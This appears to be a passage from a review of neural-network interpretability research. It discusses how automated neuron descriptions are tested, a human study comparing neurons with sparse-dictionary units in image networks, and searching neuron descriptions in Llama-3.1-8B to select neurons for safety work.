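Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still have more than one meaning, because it could add different things on different occasions, for example when its activation is positive and when it is negative.

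Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on the neurons and then write descriptions of them. In one of several tests, a language model given only a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the test compared activating passages with random text, which made it easy for the same reason that random "no" examples make a probe look too good. Suppose a neuron responds only to ski resorts in Colorado. The description "Colorado" would be too broad, but it would still separate the neuron's passages from random text very well, because random text rarely mentions the state.

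Their simulation test is harder to pass. They ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with values that a language model predicted from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. An overly broad description would do badly because it would produce activations in the wrong places. The test is also more useful for interpretation, since it measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's behaviour that the model relies on.

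Shilov and colleagues used the effect on the output to write their descriptions from the start. For each community, they gave a language model up to 100 prompts, with the top predictions before and after ablation, and asked it to focus on what had changed. With this evidence, a description of the "John" neuron was unlikely to leave out John. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can still be too broad or wrong. The prompts also include only cases where the community passed the tests, so they don't show how often the same neurons were active without mattering to the output.

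### Neurons and learned dictionaries

Most evidence about readability comes from language models or from researchers judging neurons themselves. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) instead reports three online experiments with 481 people. The experiments compared neurons in two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, with units from learned dictionaries, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

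Colin and colleagues counted a unit as interpretable if people could recognise what the images that activated it most had in common, and then identify the same pattern in new images. The dictionary units were consistently easier to interpret than the neurons, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. ResNet50 looked more interpretable than VGG16 only when the comparison used dictionary units.

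This is the strongest evidence here against inspecting neurons directly, because it comes from hundreds of people who had no stake in the answer. But it covers only two older image networks and the images that activate each unit most strongly. Cammarata reports that almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, another old image network, were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after he improved the architecture without changing the network's size or training data. If other people judge the neurons the same way, part of the advantage of dictionaries may be due to the networks that researchers happened to study.

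Arora and colleagues found that neurons in language models match autoencoder latents on verb agreement. The comparison is of how few units the behaviour needs, so it doesn't show that those neurons are easy to interpret. A researcher could reasonably use neurons to find which parts of a layer matter, and a dictionary or a method like *DUNE* to break down the ones that remain hard to describe.

### Selection when every neuron has a description

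When only a few neurons had descriptions, a shortlist saved labour. Automated descriptions can now cover every neuron in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, so a researcher can also start with the descriptions, search them for a topic and test the neurons that match.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons this way for safety research. They used a similarity search or an AI agent to go through the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activate them most, and readouts of what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the model changed its behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did.

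Searching descriptions is a convenient fourth way to draw up a shortlist because it needs no labelled examples, metric or baseline. But any error in the descriptions carries over to the search results. A search for "John" that covered only the descriptions of when neurons activate would miss the layer-28 neuron, while an attribution score on a prompt about John the Ripper could still find it. This is presumably why Shone and Dunlap also used readouts of the neurons' outputs.

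A search also can't show which neurons contributed to a particular answer. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the weakest 92.2% of activations can largely be ignored. If the same were true of Llama-3.1-8B, about 36,000 neurons would still remain for every token, and nobody could read that many descriptions.

A longer shortlist is practical when the neurons already have descriptions. Reading 200 descriptions takes much less time than writing them, so a researcher can include more of the redundant neurons that a very short list would leave out, and use the time saved to ablate them in groups.
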